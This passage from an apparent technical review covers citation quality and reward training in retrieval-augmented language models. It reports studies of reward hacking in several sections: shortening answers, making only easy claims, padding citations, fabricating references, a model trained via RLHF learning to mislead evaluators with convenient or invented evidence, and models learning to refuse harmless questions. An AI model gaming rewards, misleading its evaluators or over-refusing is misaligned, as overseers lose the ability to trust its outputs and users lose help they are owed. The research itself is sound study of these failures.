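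Citations added afterwards may even be better for checking. In *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025) compared four methods that write citations along with the answer and four that add or check them later. Human raters found that the evidence supported every claim in 78 percent of outputs when the citations came later, and in 69 percent when the model wrote them with the answer. These averages cover very different methods, so timing may not explain the difference. On a fact-checking dataset, the best method that cited while writing had more accurate citations than the post-hoc method it was compared with (94 compared with 75 percent), but it found far fewer of the expected sources.

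Whether a passage influenced the answer matters to an engineer trying to correct a mistake. If the generator wrote "1874" from memory, deleting the travel blog from the collection won't help. It also matters to a company that pays or credits publishers for the use of their pages. A system that adds citations after generating the answer could avoid misleading readers by labelling them as supporting passages instead of as the source of the answer.

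### When other passages disagree

Readers who only want to check an answer have reason to worry about how the system chose the passage. Suppose the generator writes "1874" and the pool contains these five passages, which are also invented.

| Passage | Year given | Support for "1874" | Relation to the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel blog | 1874 | 0.97 | Supports |
| Local newspaper | 1871 | 0.02 | Contradicts |
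| Keepers' log | 1871 | 0.01 | Contradicts |
| Parish history | 1871 | 0.02 | Contradicts |
| Shipping almanac | 1871 | 0.02 | Contradicts |

The reranker shows the travel blog, and this counts as a success in the support rate. The detector has made no mistake. It gives the other four passages low scores, but it would give about the same score to the visitor guide, which has no date, so a low score does not show whether a passage contradicts the answer or just doesn't address it. A reader sees one passage that supports the answer and cannot tell that four others contradict it.

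A larger pool of passages makes this problem worse because it is more likely to include a page that repeats the generator's error, and a perfect detector will give that page a high support score.

The remedy is a detector with three labels (supports, contradicts and irrelevant) that keeps its verdicts on the whole pool. In ConflictScore, Liu and colleagues split an answer into claims and have a language model label each claim against each document. If $D^{+}$ is the set of documents that support a claim and $D^{-}$ the set that contradict it, the contradiction score is

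$$\frac{|D^{-}|}{|D^{+}|+|D^{-}|},$$

which is 4/5, or 0.8, for the lighthouse. Their program took almost 10 seconds per example with one commercial model. A reranker already scores every passage against the answer, however, so a detector with a third label could provide the contradiction score at little extra cost.

On 2,293 examples, the method found 90 percent of the conflicts, and 98 percent of those it reported were real. About half of the examples come from datasets in which researchers inserted false statements, and these may be easier to spot than natural disagreements. On real web pages about controversial questions, the method reported a conflict in 16 percent of the cases that had none.

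Telling the generator about the conflicts also improved its answers somewhat. Liu and colleagues had four models answer TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions from web search results, then answer again with the conflicts pointed out. Accuracy rose by 1.0 to 4.1 points, and was 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than with a prompt that only told the model to weigh the evidence. Some of this gain may come from answering a second time.

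A contradiction score doesn't show which side is right. One question was whether it is illegal to chew gum in Singapore. The model first answered correctly that only importing and selling it are illegal, but changed its answer because several authoritative-looking documents said that chewing was illegal too. Similarly, the four passages that give 1871 could all have copied one mistaken local history.

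The best response depends on why the sources disagree. In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had experts examine web pages for 458 questions chosen because they seemed likely to produce conflicts. They then proposed a response for each type of conflict.

| Relation between the pages | Questions | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
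| Different but compatible answers | 115 | Combine them |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
| Some pages out of date | 62 | Prefer the newest information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the unreliable page |

For a question such as how many countries recognise same-sex marriage, the one page that disagrees with four others could be the only up-to-date one. In that case, the system should cite that page rather than follow the majority. Outdated pages were far more common than misinformation in this sample, so checking dates may be more useful than checking a site's reputation. Cattan and colleagues found that models often responded inappropriately to conflicts, but did much better when told to consider the type of conflict first.

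Evidence also conflicts on questions that weren't chosen to provoke disagreement. Liu and colleagues cite an earlier study that found contradictory evidence for 25 percent of open-domain questions, even unambiguous ones. A system that shows only the best supporting passage would hide these conflicts.

### Supported answers that don't help

A support score doesn't measure what an answer leaves out. In the legal answers described earlier, most cited sentences were supported, but the answers contained only 11 to 14 percent of the experts' statements.

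A support score can also be high when the citations are for details nobody asked about. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a question about how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model answered that in the novel *The Choice*, Gabby is in a coma for three months. It attached two citations to the word "novel" and three to the title, but none to "three months". Even if all five citations are correct, the reader can't check the answer.

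Some useful answers are hard to support with any short passage. Menick and colleagues mention the claim that no US president was ever an AI researcher. It is true, but proving it would take quotations that give every president's occupation. A system that returns only well-supported answers will tend to avoid such claims, or replace them with something less relevant that it can quote.

Engineers can check for these problems with a correctness or coverage score, but only on test questions, because a new question from a user has no reference answer. The score also depends on how complete the reference is. An expert may include background that a good short answer could leave out, so the scores of 11 to 14 percent probably make the legal answers look worse than they are.

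Another option is to ask people which of two answers they prefer. Raters found 67 percent of GopherCite's best ELI5 answers supported and plausible, but preferred them to the top Reddit answers only 43 percent of the time, counting ties as half. Preferences reflect qualities that a support score misses, but they don't cleanly measure usefulness either. Raters often chose based on how an answer was organised, and some found it hard to choose when both answers contained much the same information.

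## Training the generator against the detector

Training the generator with the detector's scores changes what it writes, whereas using the scores to choose a citation or an answer does not. The system can then give better-supported answers at the first attempt, without sampling 64 of them as GopherCite did. However, training carries a greater risk of over-optimisation than best-of-N does.

### Turning a support score into a reward

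In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 3,000 questions from ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5. The original model rarely cited anything, which left almost nothing to reward, so they first fine-tuned it on answers written by ChatGPT. This raised citation recall on ASQA from 14.1 to 74.8 percent, level with ChatGPT. The model therefore learned most of its citing by imitation, before any training with rewards.

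Training then used rewards for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. Each key fact in the reference answer adds 0.2 if the generated answer contains it and subtracts 0.2 if it doesn't. Each sentence adds or subtracts 0.2 depending on whether its cited passages support it, and each citation adds or subtracts 0.2 depending on whether it is relevant. The T5-11B detector that Gao and colleagues used is also used here to judge support.

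The software assigns each reward to the point in the text that earned it. Suppose the generator answers the lighthouse question with "Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1871", citing passage B, and "The lighthouse is 31 metres tall", citing passage C.

| Place in the answer | What the reward is for | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Citation of B | The citation is relevant | +0.2 |
| End of the first sentence | B supports the sentence | +0.2 |
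| Citation of C | The citation is irrelevant | −0.2 |
| End of the second sentence | C doesn't support the sentence | −0.2 |
| End of the answer | The answer contains "1871" | +0.2 |

The total is 0.2. If the software gave this total as a single reward at the end, training would make the whole answer slightly more likely, including the bad citation. With separate rewards, training can make the first citation more likely and the second less likely.

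Huang and colleagues used these rewards in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, which Menick and colleagues had also used for GopherCite. To stop the generator from moving too far from ordinary writing, the software subtracts a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward for writing token $a_t$ (a word or part of a word) after the text $g_t$ is

$$r_t=R_t-\beta\log\frac{P_\theta(a_t\mid g_t)}{P_{\text{init}}(a_t\mid g_t)}.$$

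Here $R_t$ is the sum of the rewards placed at that token, $P_\theta$ is the probability under the generator in training, and $P_{\text{init}}$ is the probability under the starting model. If training has raised a token's probability from 10 to 40 percent, the penalty for writing it is β log 4, or about 1.4β. The average penalty over the generator's answers is β times the KL divergence from the starting model.

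*Rejection sampling* instead fine-tunes the generator on its own best answers. A beam search like Self-RAG's, with eight partial answers and two possible next sentences for each, ranks the results by total reward. The best complete answer becomes a fine-tuning example, so the generator learns to write directly what it could previously find only by searching. One round of this can't improve the generator very much, because every example comes from its own earlier output. Reinforcement learning can improve it much more because it keeps sampling from the updated generator.

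### Better support at about the same correctness

The best results came from rejection sampling followed by reinforcement learning. Each cell below gives the percentage before these two steps, then after them.

| Dataset | Correctness | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 35.6 → 40.1 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 68.0 → 76.3 |
| QAMPARI | 17.3 → 16.7 | 18.7 → 19.5 | 18.9 → 20.0 |
| ELI5 | 12.0 → 11.5 | 49.7 → 60.9 | 45.7 → 60.2 |

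The citations improved most on ELI5, where recall rose by 11.2 points. Correctness improved clearly only on ASQA. The declines elsewhere are probably too small to mean much with about 1,000 questions per dataset.

Rejection sampling accounted for most of the improvement. On ELI5, it raised citation recall to 58.8 percent on its own, while reinforcement learning alone reached only 51.3 percent. Assigning rewards separately also helped, as rejection sampling reached only 54.1 percent when each answer received a single total reward.

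These gains have the same weakness as those from best-of-four, because the detector that gave the rewards also measured citation recall and precision. Raters checked the best-of-four gains and confirmed only part of those gains. Nobody made a similar check here, and training gives a generator more opportunity to learn a detector's mistakes than choosing among four answers does.

Huang and colleagues read 30 answers to see what kinds of citation errors remained. The percentages they report are consistent with a total of 19 errors. In 12 of these, the model had misread what it cited, usually by distorting a fact from a single passage. Another six were irrelevant citations, for example when no retrieved passage was useful and the model answered from memory but cited one anyway. In the last error, the model had used one passage and cited another. A reranker could have fixed that error, but not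 the misreadings.

They also tested the trained model on 2,169 questions from ExpertQA, which it had not seen in training. AutoAIS, which measures how well the model's citations support its statements, rose from 51.3 to 66.1 percent. FActScore, which estimates the share of claims that are factual, rose only from 83.5 to 83.8 percent.

The answers also became shorter, from an average of 3.4 sentences to 2.9. Shorter answers can't explain most of the improvement, because rejection sampling alone raised AutoAIS to 63.5 percent while answers still averaged 3.4 sentences. Multiplying the support rate by the number of sentences suggests that the fully trained model wrote about 4,100 supported sentences, compared with 3,700 before training and 4,700 after rejection sampling alone. A reader who values the amount of supported information might therefore prefer the model after rejection sampling alone,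 even though its AutoAIS is lower.

Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of removing some of the rewards, training separate models on each dataset with rejection sampling. Each cell shows correctness, then citation recall.

| Dataset | All rewards | Correctness reward only | Citation rewards only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 40.2 / 77.7 | 41.3 / 49.5 | 39.8 / 79.4 |
| QAMPARI | 17.5 / 20.6 | 23.1 / 16.0 | 12.6 / 20.3 |
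| ELI5 | 11.9 / 61.3 | 13.6 / 41.1 | 11.2 / 62.9 |

With only the correctness reward, the models wrote longer answers, which had more chances to include a reference fact, and their citations became much worse. With only the citation rewards, correctness fell by less than a point on ASQA and ELI5 but by almost five on QAMPARI, where the answer is a list of names. The lists were only 3 percent shorter, but a smaller share of the names were correct (17.6 percent, down from 20.7). The detector still found support for about as many of the names as before.

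### Higher scores that don't help the reader

A reward for support alone would favour copying a passage, which is the most obvious shortcut. Gao and colleagues tested one system that returns the whole top passage and another that returns only its first two sentences. Both had almost perfect citation scores. The whole-passage system did badly only on MAUVE, because a passage is much longer than a normal human answer. The two-sentence system avoids that length problem, so only its correctness score shows a problem.

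Huang and colleagues didn't reward fluency, and they left MAUVE out of their main results because it isn't always reliable. Still, their models can't usually have copied whole passages, since the passages have 100 words and answers to ASQA questions averaged about 51 tokens when the models were trained on that dataset alone. They noticed that answers stayed closer to the wording of the passages after training. A copied sentence is less likely to distort its source, but it can be a poor explanation.

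A generator can also raise its score by saying less. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) saw this directly in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, where they trained models to write long factual answers. Their scorer splits an answer into claims and checks each one against web search results rather than a cited passage. When they rewarded only the share of claims that were supported, the model learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. An answer with one correct fact scores 100 percent, the same as an answer with fifty, and is far easier to get right.

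The same bias can enter through the training examples. When Chen and colleagues trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the better one was often shorter because it left out false statements, and the model learned to be brief as well as accurate. They therefore used only pairs whose lengths differed by at most 10 percent.

Whether a reward encourages short answers depends partly on whether it adds up the scores or averages them. Under Huang and colleagues' reward for citation recall, a sentence with probability *p* of support has an expected reward of

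$$0.2p-0.2(1-p)=0.4p-0.2,$$

which is positive when *p* is above one half. Adding a sentence therefore pays whenever it is more likely than not to have support, which may be why their answers didn't shrink more. With an average, adding such a sentence would lower the score of an answer that already had full support.

Making only easy claims is harder to detect, because the answer can be long, accurate and well supported. In an early experiment by Chen and colleagues, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and instead gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law. The answer earned a high reward because the reward covered accuracy and detail but not relevance. Chen and colleagues also describe a hypothetical model that would score well under such a reward by reciting the same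 Wikipedia article in reply to every question.

Extra citations can also raise the score. Gao and colleagues' definition of precision allows several passages for the same fact, because a reader may want more than one source for an important claim. Huang and colleagues' reward adds another 0.2 for each of those citations, so a generator could collect rewards by citing five copies of the same report. This is only a prediction. In Huang and colleagues' results, citation precision rose, and the unnecessary citations they found were irrelevant ones, which the reward already penalises.

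### Citation rewards for research agents

More recent systems search the web several times and write reports with citations. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026), in *DR Tulu*, describe an open research agent with 8 billion parameters, DR Tulu, and the full reward for its citations. A judge model gives each claim a recall score *r* of 1, 0.5 or 0 for full, partial or no support, and a precision score *p* of 1 or 0 for whether the cited text is relevant. A claim without a citation gets *p* = 1, and *r* = 1 if the judge decides that it doesn't need one. The score for a claim is the harmonic mean, 2*rp*/(*r* + *p*), or 0 if both are 0. The citation reward is

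$$R_{\text{cite}}=0.6\times\text{average claim score}+0.4\times\text{share of valid citations}.$$

A citation is valid if it points to something the agent retrieved. Here is the calculation for four invented claims about the lighthouse.

| Claim | Citation | *r* | *p* | Claim score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keepers first lit the lamp in March 1871. | B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The lighthouse is 31 metres tall and painted red. | A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
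| Shipwrecks near the point stopped within a year. | None | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The lighthouse has a long and interesting history. | None, none needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average is 0.67 and both citations are valid, so the reward is 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4, or 0.80. The last sentence, an empty remark about the lighthouse's history, raises the reward by 0.07. Without it, the average would be 0.56 and the reward 0.73. An answer with only irrelevant citations would still get 0.4, as long as the citations point to retrieved text.

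Shao and colleagues don't report that DR Tulu padded its answers like this. The citation reward is a minor part of its training. Most of the signal comes from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for each question, such as whether a report mentions a particular finding. A judge model scores each criterion separately. An agent that fills its report with empty remarks would do badly on the rubric.

Another language model updates the rubric during training. It compares several answers to the same question and writes new criteria, including negative ones for bad habits. Shao and colleagues say a negative criterion could, for example, suppress copying retrieved text word for word to increase citation precision, but they measured a different case. When they trained a model on a single request for a survey paper, some answers contained irrelevant Python code. New criteria penalised the code, and it became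 less common.

Shao and colleagues used the citation reward only for the first 650 steps of the main training run. They also split a run into two branches, one with the reward and one without, and found comparable performance. The rubric may therefore have been enough to teach good citing, perhaps because its criteria come from retrieved documents.

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPRUBRIC*, adapted this reward for an agent of the same size, DeepRubric. They start from a collection of documents, find facts in it that a good report should contain, and write both the question and the rubric from those facts. The total reward is

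$$R=0.5R_{\text{rubric}}+0.2R_{\text{format}}+0.2R_{\text{cite}}+0.1R_{\text{search}},$$

where the last term rewards searching up to six times. They also changed the part of the citation reward for valid citations. It now rewards spreading citations through the report and using up to six different sources, and it ignores cited phrases shorter than 18 characters. The bonus for more sources is a possible invitation to add citations, but a weak one. Going from one source to six raises the total reward by about 0.013.

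The instructions to the judge model may encourage more copying. They describe full support partly as the statement and the source text being "almost identical". A judge that applied this literally would give a fair paraphrase a lower score. Zhu and colleagues don't report whether the agent's wording moved closer to that of its sources.

Both agents improved their citations on a benchmark of scientific questions. All of the figures below come from Zhu and colleagues.

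| Agent | Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | Before reinforcement learning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
| DR Tulu | After 1,000 steps | 90.6% | 76.1% |
| DR Tulu | After 1,900 steps | 88.6% | 73.7% |
| DeepRubric | Before reinforcement learning | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric | After 140 steps | 91.5% | 72.2% |

These results are more convincing because they come from the benchmark's official procedure rather than the training reward. DR Tulu's citations became slightly worse between steps 1,000 and 1,900, when the citation reward was off, while its content score rose from 84.8 to 89.6. The citation reward may have been helping after all, or longer reports may just be harder to cite well, and one training run isn't enough to tell which. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward in training didn't always mean a higher benchmark score.

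### Fabricated citations

Language models without access to a search engine often invent references. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, examined whether training might be responsible. Developers usually start with a *base model*, which has only learned to continue text, then fine-tune it on example answers and train it with rewards. If those rewards favour answers that look well sourced and nobody checks the sources, inventing them could earn a higher reward.

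Naboulsi gave 900 questions about US case law, academic research and medicine to twelve open models, taken from different training stages of three base models. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third about obscure ones and a third about works that don't exist. An answer counted as fabricated if at least one of its citations was. When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the share of fabricated answers rose from 34.2 to 73.7 percent for models with further training, but fell from 9.0 to 0.8 percent for base models. Asking for a longer answer without mentioning citations raised the share for models with further training only to about 45 percent, so length explains just part of the increase.

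The base models look better partly because they often left out the requested citations; one gave a citation in only 5 percent of its answers. Naboulsi later added a fourth base model, whose fabrication rate rose from 48 to 72 percent when the prompt asked for citations, much as the trained models' rates did. The increase in trained models is therefore the more dependable finding.

Naboulsi's study doesn't show that rewards caused the fabrication. He never varied the reward, and a model that follows instructions would also produce two references when asked for two. Most of the rise in fabrication came from fine-tuning on example answers, which trains models to imitate those examples. After that stage, the odds of fabrication were already 10 times those of the base models, and they reached 17 times after the later stages that use preferences or rewards. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi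 had also predicted that the rise would be steepest for obscure works, where the incentive to invent a reference is strongest, but it was not. His own verdict on whether rewards were the cause is "possibly, but not proven".

A further test shows that a carelessly designed reward could favour this behaviour. Naboulsi trained a simple model to choose between answers using only surface features, such as the number of citations and whether the journal names looked plausible. The simple model preferred the trained models' answers to those of the base models in 86 percent of pairs. This preference almost disappeared when both answers had the same number of citations, so the simple model was rewarding the number of citations rather than a scholarly appearance. The test does not show whether any developer used a reward like this.

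The fabrication rates are approximate. Naboulsi, the only annotator, checked 150 citations by hand and found that the automated procedure caught 78 percent of the fabricated ones, and that 78 percent of the citations it flagged were fabricated.

The findings also don't carry over directly to retrieval systems, because the models had no retrieved passages to cite. A system with a passage pool can reject any citation that doesn't match an entry in the pool, as the rewards for DR Tulu and DeepRubric do. The more likely failure in such a system is citing a real passage that doesn't support the claim. Naboulsi had planned to count these cases separately, but the automated judge labeled none, probably because it missed them. To test whether rewards cause fabrication, someone would have to train two copies of the same model, one with a reward that checks each source and one with a reward that only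 counts sources.

### Evidence for the defences

Combining support with other rewards has the best evidence behind it. Huang and colleagues' experiment on QAMPARI is one example. Chen and colleagues added terms for detail and relevance after seeing their models write short or irrelevant answers. For an answer with *T* claims, of which *F* have support, their reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbf{1}[\text{a judge prefers it to a reference model's answer}].$$

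Suppose a short answer makes five claims, all supported, and a long one makes 20, of which 18 are supported. The short answer has the higher share of supported claims, at 100 percent against 90 percent. With λ set to 0.1 for this example, the first two terms come to 1.01 for the short answer and 1.15 for the long one. The last term is meant to catch answers like the one about immigration law.

On six benchmarks, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 points compared with the starting model, while the number of supported claims rose by 23 percent. A judge model still rated the new answers better slightly more than half the time. Chen and colleagues trained with a fast version of their scorer and tested with the slower original. This guards against quirks of the fast version, but both versions work the same way and could share larger errors.

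*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes a simpler combined reward for models that reason before answering. It adds the correctness of the final answer to the average support for the sentences in the reasoning. The averaging means a model could offset one unsupported sentence by adding several obvious ones, but it would still need the right answer to get the other half of the reward.

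Adding a reward can also backfire. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. A large judge model estimated how often the answers exploited the reward. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the rate was 42.6 percent when the reward covered only the form of the response, and 25.5 percent when it also compared the answer with a reference. They then added a reward for describing evidence in the image, using a program that checked the description for keywords. The rate rose to 27.7 percent, apparently because the model could mention the right objects without relying on them. Models of three other sizes showed the same pattern.

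On a different task, answering questions about charts, a reward for evidence lowered the rate from 10.0 to 8.5 percent when a judge model did the checking. Yao and colleagues conclude that the checker's reliability explains the difference in results. This is plausible and fits the weakness of string matching as a detector, but the comparison is imperfect because the tasks were different and the judge that gave the rewards for charts apparently also measured the result.

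The case for a drift penalty is mostly theoretical. If training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, the best possible generator gives each answer *y* a probability

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\text{init}}(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model copies a passage in 1 percent of its answers, and these answers receive 0.5 more reward than the others. With β at 0.5, the trained generator would copy in about 3 percent of its answers. With β at 0.1, it would copy in about 60 percent. A strong penalty limits a rare good habit as much as a rare trick, because the formula includes only the reward, not the reason for it. Huang and colleagues used a drift penalty, while Zhu and colleagues set theirs to zero and still got better citations. Neither team compared training with and without one.

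Some evidence supports updating the reward during training. In Shao and colleagues' tests, fixed criteria gave scores up to 2 points lower than criteria that changed with the agent's behaviour, and the gap grew as training went on. But DeepRubric reached the same average score as DR Tulu with fixed criteria and far less training, so carefully written criteria may do as well. The updating method can also miss a flaw that all the sampled answers share. It removes any new criterion on which they all get the same score, because that criterion can't separate better answers from worse ones. If every answer copied its sources, for example, the method would remove a criterion against copying.

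Using several detectors should help only if they make different mistakes. The nearest evidence is from image generation. Yao and colleagues report that earlier researchers in that field found that combining several rewards only partly prevented exploitation.

People can check what automated rewards miss if they have enough time. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long texts and argue for its answers, using rewards that imitate human judgement. Evaluators then had three minutes to check each answer against a text of about 5,000 tokens. Depending on the reward, training increased the share of answers they approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points but barely increased the share that were correct. With one of the rewards, training raised the share of wrong answers they accepted from 41.0 to 65.1 percent.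 The model had learned to select convenient evidence or make it up.

Auditing citations is easier than this, because a rater has to read only one short passage. The result still raises concern about research agents, whose reports can cite dozens of long pages. Wen and colleagues had reliable answers for comparison only because other people had read the texts without a time limit. A few careful checks are therefore probably more useful than many hurried ones.

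Auditors can also choose their sample well. Yao and colleagues suggest looking at the answers whose reward rose after training and measuring how many of them are bad:

$$P(\text{bad answer}\mid R_{\text{after}}>R_{\text{before}}).$$

If this share is higher than the share of bad answers overall, the reward is favouring the wrong changes. For a citation system, raters could compare answers to the same 200 questions before and after training, starting with the questions where the detector score rose most.

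Rewarding a generator for admitting that it has no support is attractive in theory. Suppose a supported answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and an unsupported answer costs *c*. Answering then pays only if the probability of support is greater than

$$\frac{c}{1+c}.$$

With *c* at 1, the generator should answer when support is more likely than not. With *c* at 3, it should answer when the probability of support is above 75 percent. None of the training experiments above used such a reward. Naboulsi added a line to the prompt saying that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and the share of answers with citations fell from 68 to 32 percent. This shows that models respond to the instruction, but not what they would learn from a reward.

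The generator may learn to refuse too often. The simplest reward in Yao and colleagues' experiments strongly favoured refusals, and the models learned to refuse harmless questions. A citation system could fail the same way if its detector often rejects good paraphrases, because "I don't know" would then be the safest reply even when the right passage is in the pool.
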